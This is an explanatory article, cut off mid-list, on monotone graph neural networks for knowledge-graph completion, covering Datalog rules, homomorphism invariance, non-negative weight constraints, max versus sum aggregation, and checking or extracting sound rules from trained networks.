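# Monotone neural networks: predictions that survive added facts

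## Knowledge graphs, rules and monotone predictions

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a training procedure fits to examples. It is monotone (many papers write "monotonic") if its output never falls when its input grows. The input may be a row of numbers, which grows when some of them rise, or a knowledge graph, a collection of facts about named things, which grows when someone adds facts. For a network that takes a knowledge graph, "monotone" means that adding facts never removes an earlier prediction.

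Such networks are usually used to fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which support web search, recommendation, fraud detection and data integration. Researchers compare the networks with Datalog, a language of if-then rules from database theory in which adding facts never undoes a conclusion.

### Facts and datasets

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable GNN-Based Models over Knowledge Graphs*, introduce the subject with three facts about a reader's taste in novels:

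- Likes(Crime and Punishment)
- Author(Dostoevsky, Crime and Punishment)
- Author(Dostoevsky, The Idiot)

Likes and Author are predicates, and the names in brackets are constants. A unary predicate such as Likes takes one constant and usually gives a type or a property. A binary predicate such as Author takes two and gives a relationship. Likes is unary here because the example has only one reader; with several readers, one would write Likes(Alice, Crime and Punishment). A dataset is a finite set of facts, and the three facts here form a dataset D. Drawn as a graph, D has three nodes, two Author links from Dostoevsky, and a label on the novel that the reader likes. "Knowledge graph", "knowledge base" and "dataset" mean the same thing here.

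Real knowledge graphs are far larger but still incomplete. Wikidata has over 100 million items, yet *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes web-scale collections of this kind as holding only a small subset of all true statements. Their sources have gaps, the software that extracts facts from text misses some, and human editors have limited time. Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge base, lacked even a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, according to *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015).

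### What a missing fact means

There are two standard ways to interpret a fact's absence from a dataset. On the closed-world reading, the missing fact is false. This suits a company's list of its own employees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of a travel agent who searches a flight database for a direct flight from Oshkosh to Minsk, finds none, and tells the client that there is none. On the open-world reading, the missing fact may be true or false.

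Razniewski and colleagues illustrate the difference between the closed-world and open-world assumptions with a small set of facts about Marie Curie that includes her Polish citizenship. If the question is whether she was an Australian citizen, the closed-world answer is no and the open-world answer is "unknown". *BLADE* (2026) writes the open-world assumption in symbols. Each candidate fact i has a value yᵢ, which is 1 if the fact is true, and a value oᵢ, which is 1 if the graph contains it, and oᵢ = 0 does not imply yᵢ = 0.

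Knowledge graphs built from the web normally use the open-world reading, which, applied strictly, never allows a "no" based on a missing fact. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. Unless the data include another composer for it, the answer has to be "maybe". The problem is worst for conditions with "not" in them. As Razniewski and colleagues point out, a search for prize-winners who are not US citizens returns nothing, because any winner's US citizenship might be missing from the data.

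*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) defines knowledge-base completion as extending an incomplete graph with all the missing facts that hold in its complete version, which nobody knows in advance. This makes the results hard to score, because a predicted fact that is absent from the test data may be false, or it may be true and missing from the data. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) notes that the number of true facts still missing is also unknown.

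### One round of a Datalog rule

One way to complete a graph is to write down rules. A Datalog rule has the form

B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ → H

where ∧ means "and". The conditions B₁ to Bₙ are the rule's body and the conclusion H is its head. All of them look like facts except that variables may stand in place of constants. Tena Cucala and colleagues use this rule for the novels:

Author(x, y₁) ∧ Author(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₁) → Recommend(y₂)

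In words: if x wrote both y₁ and y₂, and the reader likes y₁, recommend y₂.

To apply a rule, replace each variable with a constant, the same one wherever the variable occurs. If every condition has then become a fact in the dataset, the replacement is a match, and the rule derives its head under the same replacement. One round of application collects the results of all matches:

T(D) = the set of all Hν such that B₁ν, …, Bₙν are all in D

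Here ν is the replacement and Hν is the head after the replacement. In the novels example, replacing x with Dostoevsky, y₁ with Crime and Punishment and y₂ with The Idiot gives Recommend(The Idiot). The rule doesn't require y₁ and y₂ to differ, so both can be Crime and Punishment, and the rule also recommends that book, which the reader already likes. Adding the condition y₁ ≠ y₂ would prevent this. Plain Datalog has no such condition, but *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues, 2023) allows it.

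A set of rules is a program, and one round of a program pools what each of its rules derives. Database systems usually run more than one round. In *Modern Datalog*, Krötzsch (2025) gives a family-tree example with five initial facts about parents. The program needs four rounds to conclude that Eiko is a common ancestor of Alice and Finley, because each round builds on the facts from the one before. The textbook chapter *Datalog* likewise repeats the round until no new facts appear, and its operator keeps the input facts in its output. The work on graph networks compares a network with a single round and counts only the derived facts as output, so T(D) above contains only two Recommend facts.

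### Why added facts cannot undo a derivation

Suppose we add Likes(War and Peace) and Author(Tolstoy, War and Peace) to D. The facts behind Recommend(The Idiot) are still in D, so the rule still derives it. The rule also derives a new conclusion, Recommend(War and Peace). The same reasoning applies to other rules of this kind, because a match requires certain facts to be present and adding facts removes none.

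Now give the rule one negated condition:

Author(x, y₁) ∧ Author(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₁) ∧ not Read(y₂) → Recommend(y₂)

By the usual convention, "not Read(y₂)" holds when the dataset contains no Read fact for y₂. On D the rule still recommends The Idiot. If Read(The Idiot) is added, the recommendation disappears, because it depended on that fact being absent. The travel agent's "no direct flight" would likewise no longer hold if the airline entered one.

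Monotonicity fails when a rule infers something from the absence of a fact, not merely because the rule has negative content. A dataset could have a predicate Unread and contain the fact Unread(The Idiot). A rule with Unread(y₂) as a condition is ordinary Datalog, and its conclusions survive the addition of any fact, even the conflicting Read(The Idiot). Few knowledge graphs allow this, since most cannot express that something is false.

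The definition of monotonicity drops the rules and keeps the behaviour. Treat a model as a map T that takes a dataset D and returns the dataset T(D) of facts that it predicts. The model is monotone under fact addition if, for all datasets D and D′,

D ⊆ D′ implies T(D) ⊆ T(D′)

where ⊆ means that the right-hand set contains everything in the left-hand one. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, prove exactly this statement for a class of neural models.

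The condition must hold for every one of infinitely many pairs of datasets. A single pair on which a prediction disappears refutes it, but no number of successful tests can prove it, so a guarantee has to be based on how the model works. Monotone predictions can also be wrong. A model that never predicts anything is monotone, and so is one that predicts every possible fact about the constants in its input.

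### Renaming and merging things

When Datalog rules contain no constants, their predictions also depend only on the pattern of the facts, not on the names of the constants in them. Homomorphisms capture this property. A homomorphism from D to D′ is a map h from constants to constants that turns every fact of D into a fact of D′, written h(D) ⊆ D′. It may send two constants to the same one, and is called injective if it never does.

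A model T is monotone under homomorphisms if every homomorphism from D to D′ is also a homomorphism from T(D) to T(D′). This means that if we rename the things in D, possibly merging some, and add any facts, every old prediction still holds under the new names. Plain monotonicity is the special case in which the homomorphism changes no names. Requiring the condition only for injective homomorphisms, which never merge things, gives a property of intermediate strength. Four rules about the novels show how the three properties differ.

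| Rule | Monotone under added facts | Under injective homomorphisms | Under all homomorphisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author(x, y₁) ∧ Author(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₁) → Recommend(y₂) | yes | yes | yes |
| The same rule with y₁ ≠ y₂ | yes | yes | no |
| Author(Dostoevsky, y) → Recommend(y) | yes | no | no |
| The first rule with not Read(y₂) | no | no | no |

The rule that mentions Dostoevsky by name keeps its conclusions when facts are added, but it derives nothing if Dostoevsky is renamed Tolstoy throughout the data. The rule with the inequality fails when constants are merged. If h maps both novels to a single constant, Book, the merged dataset is {Author(Dostoevsky, Book), Likes(Book)}. It has no two different books for y₁ and y₂, so the rule can't derive Recommend(Book), the counterpart of Recommend(The Idiot). The original rule does derive it, because it lets y₁ and y₂ be the same book.

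*A note on monadic datalog on unranked trees* (2013) states that full Datalog queries have these properties, as single rounds do. A weaker property allows some negation by requiring predictions to survive only embeddings, which *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) studies. An embedding places an exact copy of the old graph inside a new one. New nodes may appear and may link to old ones, but the old nodes gain no labels and no links among themselves. The condition "not Read(The Idiot)" survives every embedding, because it becomes false only if The Idiot, an old node, gains the label Read. A model with this weaker property therefore keeps its predictions when new nodes are added, but may change them when old nodes gain labels or links among themselves.

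### What a graph neural network computes

Writing rules by hand is slow, and the right ones are often unknown. A graph neural network learns the map T from examples instead. It turns the dataset into a graph with numbers on it, transforms the numbers, and turns the result back into facts.

The simplest encoding, which Tena Cucala and colleagues call canonical in their 2023 paper, turns each constant into a node and each binary fact into a link whose colour represents the predicate. Each node has a list of numbers, one for each unary predicate. A number is 1 if the dataset contains the corresponding fact about the constant and 0 otherwise. In the novels example, the node for Crime and Punishment has a 1 for Likes, and every other number is 0.

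The network then updates each node's list in layers. In each layer, it aggregates the lists of the node's neighbours, position by position, by taking the maximum, the sum or the mean. It then uses the learned weights to combine the result with the node's own list into a new list. After the last layer, a threshold turns each number into 1 or 0, and a 1 in the position for Recommend becomes a predicted fact.

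Two layers are enough for the recommendation if the Author links run in both directions. In the first layer, the Dostoevsky node receives the 1 from Crime and Punishment and can record that the reader likes a neighbouring book. In the second layer, both novels receive that information from the Dostoevsky node, and the network recommends both, as the rule did. With L layers, a node's final numbers depend only on what lies within L steps of it.

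Adding a fact to the dataset turns a 0 into a 1, adds a link, or adds a node. Whether a prediction can then disappear depends on the weights and the aggregation. In a general network, weights may be negative, so a new 1 can lower another number below its threshold. *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* (2026) calls a graph network monotonic if all its aggregation, combination and classification functions are non-decreasing, and proves that such networks keep their predictions under injective homomorphisms but not under all homomorphisms.

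The counterexample needs only three nodes, one linked to the other two, like Dostoevsky and his two novels. A network might add 1 for each book linked to an author and predict Prolific(Dostoevsky) when the sum reaches 2. Adding books can only raise the sum, but merging the two novels into one lowers it to 1, and the prediction is lost. A network that takes the maximum avoids this problem because the maximum is 1 whether there are two novels or one. The same work proves that monotonic networks with maximum aggregation keep their predictions under all homomorphisms. Sum aggregation therefore corresponds to rules with the condition y₁ ≠ y₂, and maximum aggregation to rules without it.

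### Monotone and non-monotonic logic

Logicians knew about monotonicity long before anyone built it into a neural network. Classical logic is monotone, meaning that a sentence that follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that includes them. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007) write in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* that "adding information never invalidates any conclusions" in classical logic. They contrast this with commonsense reasoning, in which people draw plausible conclusions by assuming that the world is normal.

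The standard example of nonmonotonic reasoning is a bird called Tweety. People who are told that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, then withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logic programmers write this as the rule "flies if bird and not penguin", where "not penguin" counts as true unless the program can prove that Tweety is a penguin, as with "not Read" above. John McCarthy, Raymond Reiter and others began to build formal systems for such reasoning in the late 1970s, and by 1980 the field was established enough for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* to publish a special issue on it.

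Many non-monotonic logicians still ask for a weaker form of stability called Cautious Monotony, which requires that adding a conclusion to the premises it came from should not remove any other conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in Reiter's default logic where this fails. A monotone model always satisfies it. The dataset D combined with the predictions T(D) contains everything in D, so the model still makes all of those predictions after a user adds them to D as facts.

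Monotone logic is nevertheless an odd fit for completion. In a deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion, so added facts never give a reason to retract it. A predicted link goes beyond the data. Philosophers call such reasoning ampliative, meaning that the premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it, and a careful reasoner stays ready to retract it. A monotone network's predictions are ampliative, yet added facts can't remove them, as if they had been deduced. Suppose the network has learned the Dostoevsky rule, and the reader then tries The Idiot and hates it. The network will keep recommending the book even if someone adds Dislikes(The Idiot) to the dataset.

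## How non-negative weights make a graph neural network monotone

Added facts cannot remove a network's predictions if they cannot lower any number the network computes. In their 2022 paper, Tena Cucala and colleagues achieved this with a fairly ordinary graph neural network by allowing no negative weights and putting a few conditions on the functions the network applies.

### The layer formula

Write v₀ for the initial list of 0s and 1s at node v. Layer k computes a new list vₖ from the lists of the layer before:

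vₖ = σ( Aₖvₖ₋₁ + Σ Bₖᶜ max{wₖ₋₁ : w ∈ Nᶜ(v)} + bₖ )

The sum Σ runs over the link colours c. The other symbols mean the following:

- vₖ₋₁ is the node's own list after the previous layer, and wₖ₋₁ is the list of a neighbour w.
- Nᶜ(v) is the set of nodes that a link of colour c joins to v.
- max takes the largest number among those neighbours, separately for each position. From the lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) it makes (1, 1), which neither neighbour has.
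- Aₖ and Bₖᶜ are matrices, that is, tables of weights. The entry of Aₖ in row i and column j fixes how much the node's old j-th number counts towards its new i-th number. Bₖᶜ does the same for the neighbours' numbers, with a separate matrix for each colour.
- bₖ is the bias, a list of constants that the layer adds whatever the data.
- σ is the activation function, which the layer applies to each number separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone.

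After the last layer, L, the classification function applies the threshold t. Training adjusts the matrices and biases, while the designer chooses σ beforehand.

The matrix sizes depend on the number of predicates, not the number of constants. The same trained network therefore runs on any dataset that uses the same predicates, even one about entirely different things, so it makes sense to state a guarantee about all such datasets.

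To make the network monotone, Tena Cucala and colleagues require every entry of Aₖ and Bₖᶜ to be 0 or more. The biases can be any numbers. The activation and classification functions must be increasing, though they may have flat stretches, such as the left half of ReLU. The activation function must also never output a negative number.

### Following an added fact through the layers

In the canonical encoding, an added fact can only turn a 0 into a 1 or add links and nodes. The 2022 paper's richer encoding also creates nodes for pairs of constants, such as (Dostoevsky, The Idiot), so that the network can predict binary facts about them. If a pair already has a node, another fact about it only turns a 0 into a 1.

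In both encodings, adding a fact never removes a node or a link, or turns a 1 into a 0. The proof depends on this. If each node had an extra number that was 1 when the dataset contained no unary fact about it, adding its first unary fact would lower that number to 0, and the guarantee would fail before the first layer.

Suppose D ⊆ D′ are two datasets. Let vₖ be a node's list when the network runs on D, and v′ₖ the same node's list when it runs on D′. Then vₖ ≤ v′ₖ in every position, for every node of D and every layer. To prove this by induction, we check the starting lists and then show that if the inequality holds at one layer, it holds at the next.

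At layer 0, the claim holds because the encoding of D′ keeps every 1 from the encoding of D.

For the step from layer k−1 to layer k, compare the parts of the formula one by one:

1. The node's own numbers are at least as large in D′, by the claim for layer k−1. Multiplying both sides of an inequality by a weight that is 0 or more preserves it, so Aₖvₖ₋₁ ≤ Aₖv′ₖ₋₁.
2. Every neighbour in D is still a neighbour in D′, with numbers at least as large. Any additional neighbour has numbers that are 0 or more. Neither the maximum nor the sum over the neighbours can fall, and the weights in Bₖᶜ again preserve the inequality.
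3. The bias is the same in both runs.
4. The number that enters σ is therefore at least as large in D′, and an increasing σ keeps it so.

The threshold t applied after layer L also preserves the order. A number that reaches t on D still reaches t on D′, so the network predicts from D′ every fact it predicted from D. Nodes that occur only in D′ need no separate check, because the network made no predictions about them from D.

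*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* gives this induction for sum aggregation. The 2022 paper proves a stronger result for max aggregation that also covers merging nodes.

### What each restriction is for

A negative weight lets a network express "not". Suppose a node's number for Recommend is 1 when the reader likes another book by the author, and the network subtracts 1 if the dataset contains a Read fact for the book. Adding Read(The Idiot) then lowers the result from 1 − 0 = 1 to 1 − 1 = 0, so the recommendation disappears, as it did for the rule with "not Read(y₂)". Banning negative weights is sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary, because a negative weight on a number that can only fall as facts are added produces a number that can only rise.

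Biases can be negative because they do not depend on the data, so an added fact cannot change them. At least one must be negative for ReLU to have any effect, because ReLU only changes negative numbers and everything else inside the brackets is 0 or more. Without a negative bias, a sum network would add up weighted inputs in every layer and apply a single threshold at the end. A negative bias makes it possible for a hidden layer to require that several things hold together.

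A network with non-negative weights can still fail to be monotone if its activation function σ decreases anywhere. For example, if σ were the absolute value, the output would fall from 1 to 0 as the weighted sum rose from −1 to 0.

Negative outputs are banned because an added link can give a node a new neighbour, and a negative value from that neighbour can lower the aggregate. ELU, a common variant of ReLU, is increasing but gives outputs between −1 and 0 for negative inputs. Suppose a node has one neighbour with the value 1, and an added link brings in a second with the value −0.5. The sum falls from 1 to 0.5. The maximum stays at 1, but it can fall when the node had no neighbours before. Tena Cucala and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on maximum and sum networks, set the aggregate over no neighbours to 0, so a first neighbour with the value −0.5 would lower the maximum from 0 to −0.5.

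The 2023 paper also rules out the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, because the paper's translation of networks into rules needs activations that can grow without limit. The sigmoid is increasing and never negative, so the induction above still works for it, and the 2022 definition allows it.

The proof works for any threshold t, as long as it is the same for both datasets, so a developer can tune it after training without losing the guarantee. Morris and colleagues do this by choosing the threshold that gives the best accuracy on a separate validation set.

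### A worked example

Suppose a bookseller wants to suggest boxed sets. Each book is a node with a single number, which is 1 if the reader likes the book. A fact Series(x, y) links book x to another book y in the same publisher's series, and y then counts as a neighbour of x. The network has one layer, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1:

new value = ReLU(own value + aggregated neighbours − 1)

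It predicts BoxSet(x) if the new value of x is at least 1. The table tracks The Idiot as facts are added, and each row includes the facts from the rows above.

| Facts added | Neighbours' values | New value with maximum | New value with sum | BoxSet(The Idiot)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes(The Idiot) | none | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | no |
| Series(The Idiot, Demons), Likes(Demons) | 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | yes |
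| Series(The Idiot, War and Peace) | 1, 0 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | yes |
| Likes(War and Peace) | 1, 1 | ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 + 2 − 1) = 2 | yes |

The third row adds a neighbour with the value 0, which changes neither the maximum nor the sum. The mean would drop from 1 to ½, and the prediction would be lost. Mean networks therefore need a separate analysis, even with non-negative weights, and Morris and Horrocks (2025) provide one in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*.

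With the maximum, this network computes an "and". It makes the prediction exactly when the reader likes the book and also likes at least one neighbour, which is the rule

Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) → BoxSet(x)

The 2023 paper uses the same trick for any number of conditions. If there are n inputs, each 0 or 1, every input gets the weight 1 and the bias is 1 − n. The result after ReLU is 1 if all n conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With two conditions the bias is −1, as here. The paper turns whole sets of rules into networks by stacking such tests in layers.

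With the sum, the same weights do something else. Take Poor Folk, which the reader has not marked as liked, and link it to two books that the reader does like. Its new value is ReLU(0 + 2 − 1) = 1, so the network predicts BoxSet(Poor Folk). The second neighbour has made up for the missing Likes fact. The sum network therefore follows the rule above and also this one:

Series(x, y₁) ∧ Likes(y₁) ∧ Series(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₂) ∧ y₁ ≠ y₂ → BoxSet(x)

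Both versions are monotone under added facts, but weights chosen to express an "and" with maximum give a different classifier with sum.

### Maximum and sum when nodes merge

Like the prediction Prolific(Dostoevsky) earlier, BoxSet(Poor Folk) can disappear in a merger. Suppose Poor Folk's two liked neighbours are Demons and The Possessed, two English titles of the same novel, and a curator merges them. With the sum, the new value of Poor Folk falls from 1 to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. With the maximum, it is 0 before and after the merger, so the network doesn't predict BoxSet(Poor Folk) in either case.

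The induction shows where the sum fails. Let h be a homomorphism from D to D′. We now need to prove that each node v has numbers no larger than those of its counterpart h(v) in D′. Suppose this holds at layer k−1. Then every neighbour w of v has a counterpart h(w) among the neighbours of h(v), with numbers at least as large.

That is enough for the maximum, because the neighbour with the largest number has a counterpart whose number is at least as large. This holds even if several neighbours share a counterpart.

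This is not enough for the sum, because if h sends two neighbours of v to the same node, the sum for v has two terms where the sum for h(v) may have only one. When h is injective, the neighbours map to different nodes, so the sums can be compared term by term. Maximum networks are therefore monotone under all homomorphisms, but sum networks only under injective ones. Tena Cucala and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the maximum in 2022, although the sum was more common in the literature.

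The 2023 paper defines aggregations between the maximum and the sum, which add up only the m largest numbers, counting repeated values separately. With m = 3, the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 give 5 + 2 + 2 = 9. Setting m to 1 gives the maximum, and removing the limit gives the sum. The induction for added facts works for every m, but with m of 2 or more, a network can detect that a node has two neighbours, so it can lose a prediction when they merge.

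Wałęga and Cuenca Grau show that non-negative weights lose no monotone classifier, even in comparison with networks whose layers may use any non-decreasing functions.

Sum and maximum aggregation protect predictions equally when facts are only added, because adding facts never merges nodes. Nodes are merged when someone cleans the data and finds two entries for one thing. In the example, losing the prediction was arguably correct, because the sum network had made it by counting one novel twice. The maximum network is stable under mergers because it cannot count, so it also cannot make predictions that need counting, such as that an author is prolific.

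### Keeping the weights non-negative during training

The proof depends only on the final weights, so any training method works if it produces matrices with no negative entries. Anyone with access to the trained network can check this by reading the matrices. Ordinary training won't produce such matrices by itself. It repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors, and nothing stops a weight from becoming negative.

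The simplest remedy, called clamping, is to set every negative weight to 0 after each training step. Morris and colleagues train their monotone networks this way, following earlier work on graph networks. They use Adam, a standard optimiser, without changing its steps. A clamped weight can rise again at the next step if a larger value would reduce the loss.

When they first tried clamping, the weights only drifted towards 0. A network whose weights are all 0 gives every node the same numbers whatever its input, so it is monotone but useless. Morris and colleagues traced the drift to a lack of signal from the true facts. For each true fact, their training data contained ten false ones, made by replacing the predicate at random. An unconstrained network can learn to reject a false fact by making some weight negative, but a non-negative network has to shrink its weights or lower its biases,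 which also lowers the scores of true facts. They solved the problem by multiplying the loss from true facts by 50, a factor they found by trial on benchmark data.

The alternative to clamping is reparameterisation. The optimiser adjusts a free number u, which may be negative, and the network computes the weight w from u with a formula that never gives a negative result. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, squares the free numbers in monotone networks that model stress in soft biological tissue. *CANN-EUCLID* (2026), which also models materials, uses the softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ), so that Adam can run without constraints. The formulas differ in how strongly the training signal reaches u and in whether a weight can be exactly 0.

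| Method | Weight used by the network | Training signal for w is multiplied by | Can the weight be exactly 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | w, reset to 0 if a step makes it negative | 1 | yes |
| Square | u² | 2u | only if u = 0 |
| Absolute value | u without its sign | 1 or −1 | only if u = 0 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eᵘ) | a number between 0 and 1 | no |

With squaring, training can get stuck at 0. The signal for u is 2u times the signal for w, so it vanishes when u = 0, even if a larger weight would improve the predictions. *A lift for input-convex neural net training* (2026) warns that squaring can cause this problem in another kind of network that needs non-negative weights. The absolute value doesn't weaken the signal, but it has a kink at 0, and an optimiser with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across it without landing on it.

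Softplus has no false resting points of this kind, but its training signal fades as u becomes more negative. At u = −5 both the weight and the factor in the table are about 0.007, so a weight that has become small is slow to grow again. The signal can also fade with clamping. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) notes that when a network has non-negative weights and bounded activations such as the sigmoid, poorly chosen starting weights can make the training signal vanish.

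Exact zeros matter in graph networks because a sum over neighbours can add up small influences without limit. A weight of 0 means that one number has no influence on another, whereas softplus can only make the influence small. With a weight of 0.007, 150 neighbours with the value 1 contribute about 1 in total, enough to reach the threshold in the boxed-set example. The network would still be monotone, but on a large enough dataset it could make predictions from a link whose weight training had reduced almost to 0.

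## Checking and extracting the rules a monotone network follows

We can rarely work out what a trained network will predict by reading its weights. We could work out the boxed-set network's rule by hand because it has only two weights and one bias, but this is hopeless with thousands of weights. If a network is monotone, we can check whether it follows a given rule on every possible dataset by running it on just a few datasets, each with no more facts than the rule has conditions.

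r(D) denotes the facts that one round of a rule r derives from a dataset D, and M(D) denotes the facts that a network M predicts from D. The rule is sound for M if r(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D, meaning that M predicts every fact the rule derives and possibly others. Soundness depends only on the network's predictions, so a sound rule can be false. For example, the rule that everyone born in Paris speaks Dutch can be sound for a network trained on bad data. A set of rules is complete for M if it derives everything that M predicts, and equivalent to M if it is both sound and complete.

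### One small dataset for a maximum network

Take the boxed-set network with maximum aggregation and the rule

Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) → BoxSet(x)

We can check the rule by replacing x and y with two different made-up constants, a and b. The conditions become the dataset {Likes(a), Series(a, b), Likes(b)}. On this dataset, the network computes the value ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 for a and predicts BoxSet(a), which is the rule's conclusion. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved in 2022 that this single run is enough to show that the rule is sound.

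This holds because maximum networks are monotone under all homomorphisms. Suppose the rule's conditions match in a dataset D, with x as The Idiot and y as Demons. The map that sends a to The Idiot and b to Demons turns every fact of the test dataset into a fact of D, so it is a homomorphism. Since the network predicts BoxSet(a) on the test dataset, it also predicts BoxSet(The Idiot) on D. The same argument works for any match in any dataset, even one where x and y are the same book, because a homomorphism may map a and b to the same book.

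If the run does not produce the conclusion, the rule is not sound, and the test dataset is a counterexample. For instance, the rule Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y) → BoxSet(x) gives the dataset {Series(a, b), Likes(b)}. The rule derives BoxSet(a) from this dataset, but the network computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and predicts nothing.

### Every permitted merger for a sum network

Sum networks can lose predictions when constants merge, so a single run with different constants can mislead. Consider this rule for the boxed-set network with sum aggregation:

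Series(x, y₁) ∧ Likes(y₁) ∧ Series(x, y₂) ∧ Likes(y₂) → BoxSet(x)

With three different constants, the network predicts BoxSet, as it did for Poor Folk. But y₁ and y₂ may also be the same book. The rule then still derives BoxSet, but the network no longer predicts it, just as it stopped doing so for Poor Folk when the two liked neighbours merged. The rule is therefore unsound, which can be detected only by checking the merged dataset.

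The test for sum networks therefore tries every merger of variables that the rule permits. For a rule with n variables, it takes n constants, substitutes them for the variables in every way that satisfies the rule's inequalities, and runs the network on each resulting dataset. The rule is sound exactly when every run gives the matching conclusion. Adding y₁ ≠ y₂ to the rule above excludes the merger that made it fail. The revised rule still allows x to equal one of its neighbours, but then x is a liked book and its value is ReLU(1 + 2 − 1) = 2, and it passes every run.

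Morris and colleagues illustrate the test with the rule

P₁(x, y) ∧ U₁(x) → P₂(x, y)

The rule's conclusion is a link, so the network needs a scoring function, which turns the numbers of two nodes into a score for a possible link between them. A very small network is enough for this rule. It gives each node a single number, which is the node's own U₁ number plus the sum of the U₁ numbers of all nodes with a P₁ link to it. The score for P₂(x, y) is x's number times y's number, and the network predicts the link if the score is at least 1. Two variables and two constants give four substitutions.

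| x | y | Test dataset | Required prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | U₁(a), P₁(a, a) | P₂(a, a) | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| a | b | U₁(a), P₁(a, b) | P₂(a, b) | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| b | b | U₁(b), P₁(b, b) | P₂(b, b) | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| b | a | U₁(b), P₁(b, a) | P₂(b, a) | 1 × 1 = 1 |

All four scores reach the threshold, so the rule is sound. The last two rows repeat the first two with a and b swapped. A graph network's output does not depend on names, so two runs are enough. Skipping such copies saves a lot of work on rules with more variables. Three variables have 27 substitutions but only 5 patterns of merging, and four have 256 substitutions but only 15 patterns.

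On the dataset in the second row, both nodes have the number 1, so this network also predicts P₂(b, a), P₂(a, a) and P₂(b, b). The rule derives none of these, but it doesn't have to in order to be sound.

### Why the test is correct

*Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* gives the proof for sum aggregation. Suppose the rule, with conditions B₁, …, Bₘ and conclusion H, passes every run. Take any dataset D and any match μ of the rule in D. We need to show that the network predicts Hμ from D.

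1. The match uses no more constants than the rule has variables. Rename these constants, one to one, to constants of the test. The result is a substitution ν that the test has covered, because a one-to-one renaming keeps different constants different and so respects the rule's inequalities.
2. Since the rule passed, the network predicts Hν from the dataset {B₁ν, …, Bₘν}.
3. The network's output does not depend on names. Undoing the renaming shows that it predicts Hμ from {B₁μ, …, Bₘμ}.
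4. All these facts are in D. The network is monotone, so it also predicts Hμ from D.

For the other direction, suppose the rule fails the run for some substitution ν. The test dataset contains all the rule's conditions under ν, so the rule derives Hν from it. The network does not predict Hν, so the rule is unsound.

Only step 4 uses monotonicity. For an unconstrained network, a failed run still refutes a rule, but passing every run does not prove it, because D may contain a further fact that counts against the prediction through a negative weight.

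A scoring function scores every pair of nodes, so it can predict links for rules whose conclusion contains a variable that appears in none of the conditions. To test such a rule, Morris and colleagues add a dummy fact about the constant that stands for this variable, so that the constant has a node in the test dataset's graph.

### How a prediction becomes a rule

The test checks rules that someone has proposed. To describe a network completely, we also need a finite list of candidate rules certain to include every rule that matters. The 2022 paper shows that such a list exists for maximum networks by turning each prediction into a rule that explains it.

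The two-layer maximum network recommends The Idiot because the reader likes Crime and Punishment. The rule for this recommendation starts with a variable x for The Idiot and gains a condition for every unary fact about the book, but there are none in this example.

In the last layer, the number for The Idiot depends on its neighbours only through maximums. For each link colour and each position in the list, it is enough to keep one neighbour that attains the maximum, and the others can go. The only neighbour is Dostoevsky, who gets a variable z and the condition Author(z, x). One layer down, the neighbours of Dostoevsky are the two novels, and Crime and Punishment has the largest number for Likes. It gets a variable y and the conditions Author(z, y) and Likes(y). The result is

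Author(z, x) ∧ Author(z, y) ∧ Likes(y) → Recommend(x)

This is the Datalog rule about novels from the start, with different letters. Even if D contained a thousand other novels by Dostoevsky, the rule would stay the same length, because one liked novel is enough to reach the maximum.

Turning the conditions of such a rule into a test dataset shows that the rule is always sound. For every maximum that mattered in D, the test dataset has a neighbour with the same number and none with a larger one. The network therefore computes the same final numbers for x as it did for the original constant and makes the same prediction, so the rule passes the test for soundness.

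The conditions of these rules form a tree around x. If the construction returns to a node it has already used, it introduces a new variable to avoid a cycle. The tree is at most L steps deep for a network with L layers. With the canonical encoding, a variable i steps from x has at most f · (L − i) children, where f is the number of link colours times the length of the longest list in any layer. A fixed set of predicates allows only finitely many trees of this size, so testing all the corresponding rules and keeping the sound ones gives a program equivalent to the network.

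For the boxed-set network with the maximum, f and L are both 1, so x has at most one child. If Likes and Series are the only input predicates, six sets of conditions are possible:

- no conditions
- Likes(x)
- Series(x, y)
- Likes(x) ∧ Series(x, y)
- Series(x, y) ∧ Likes(y)
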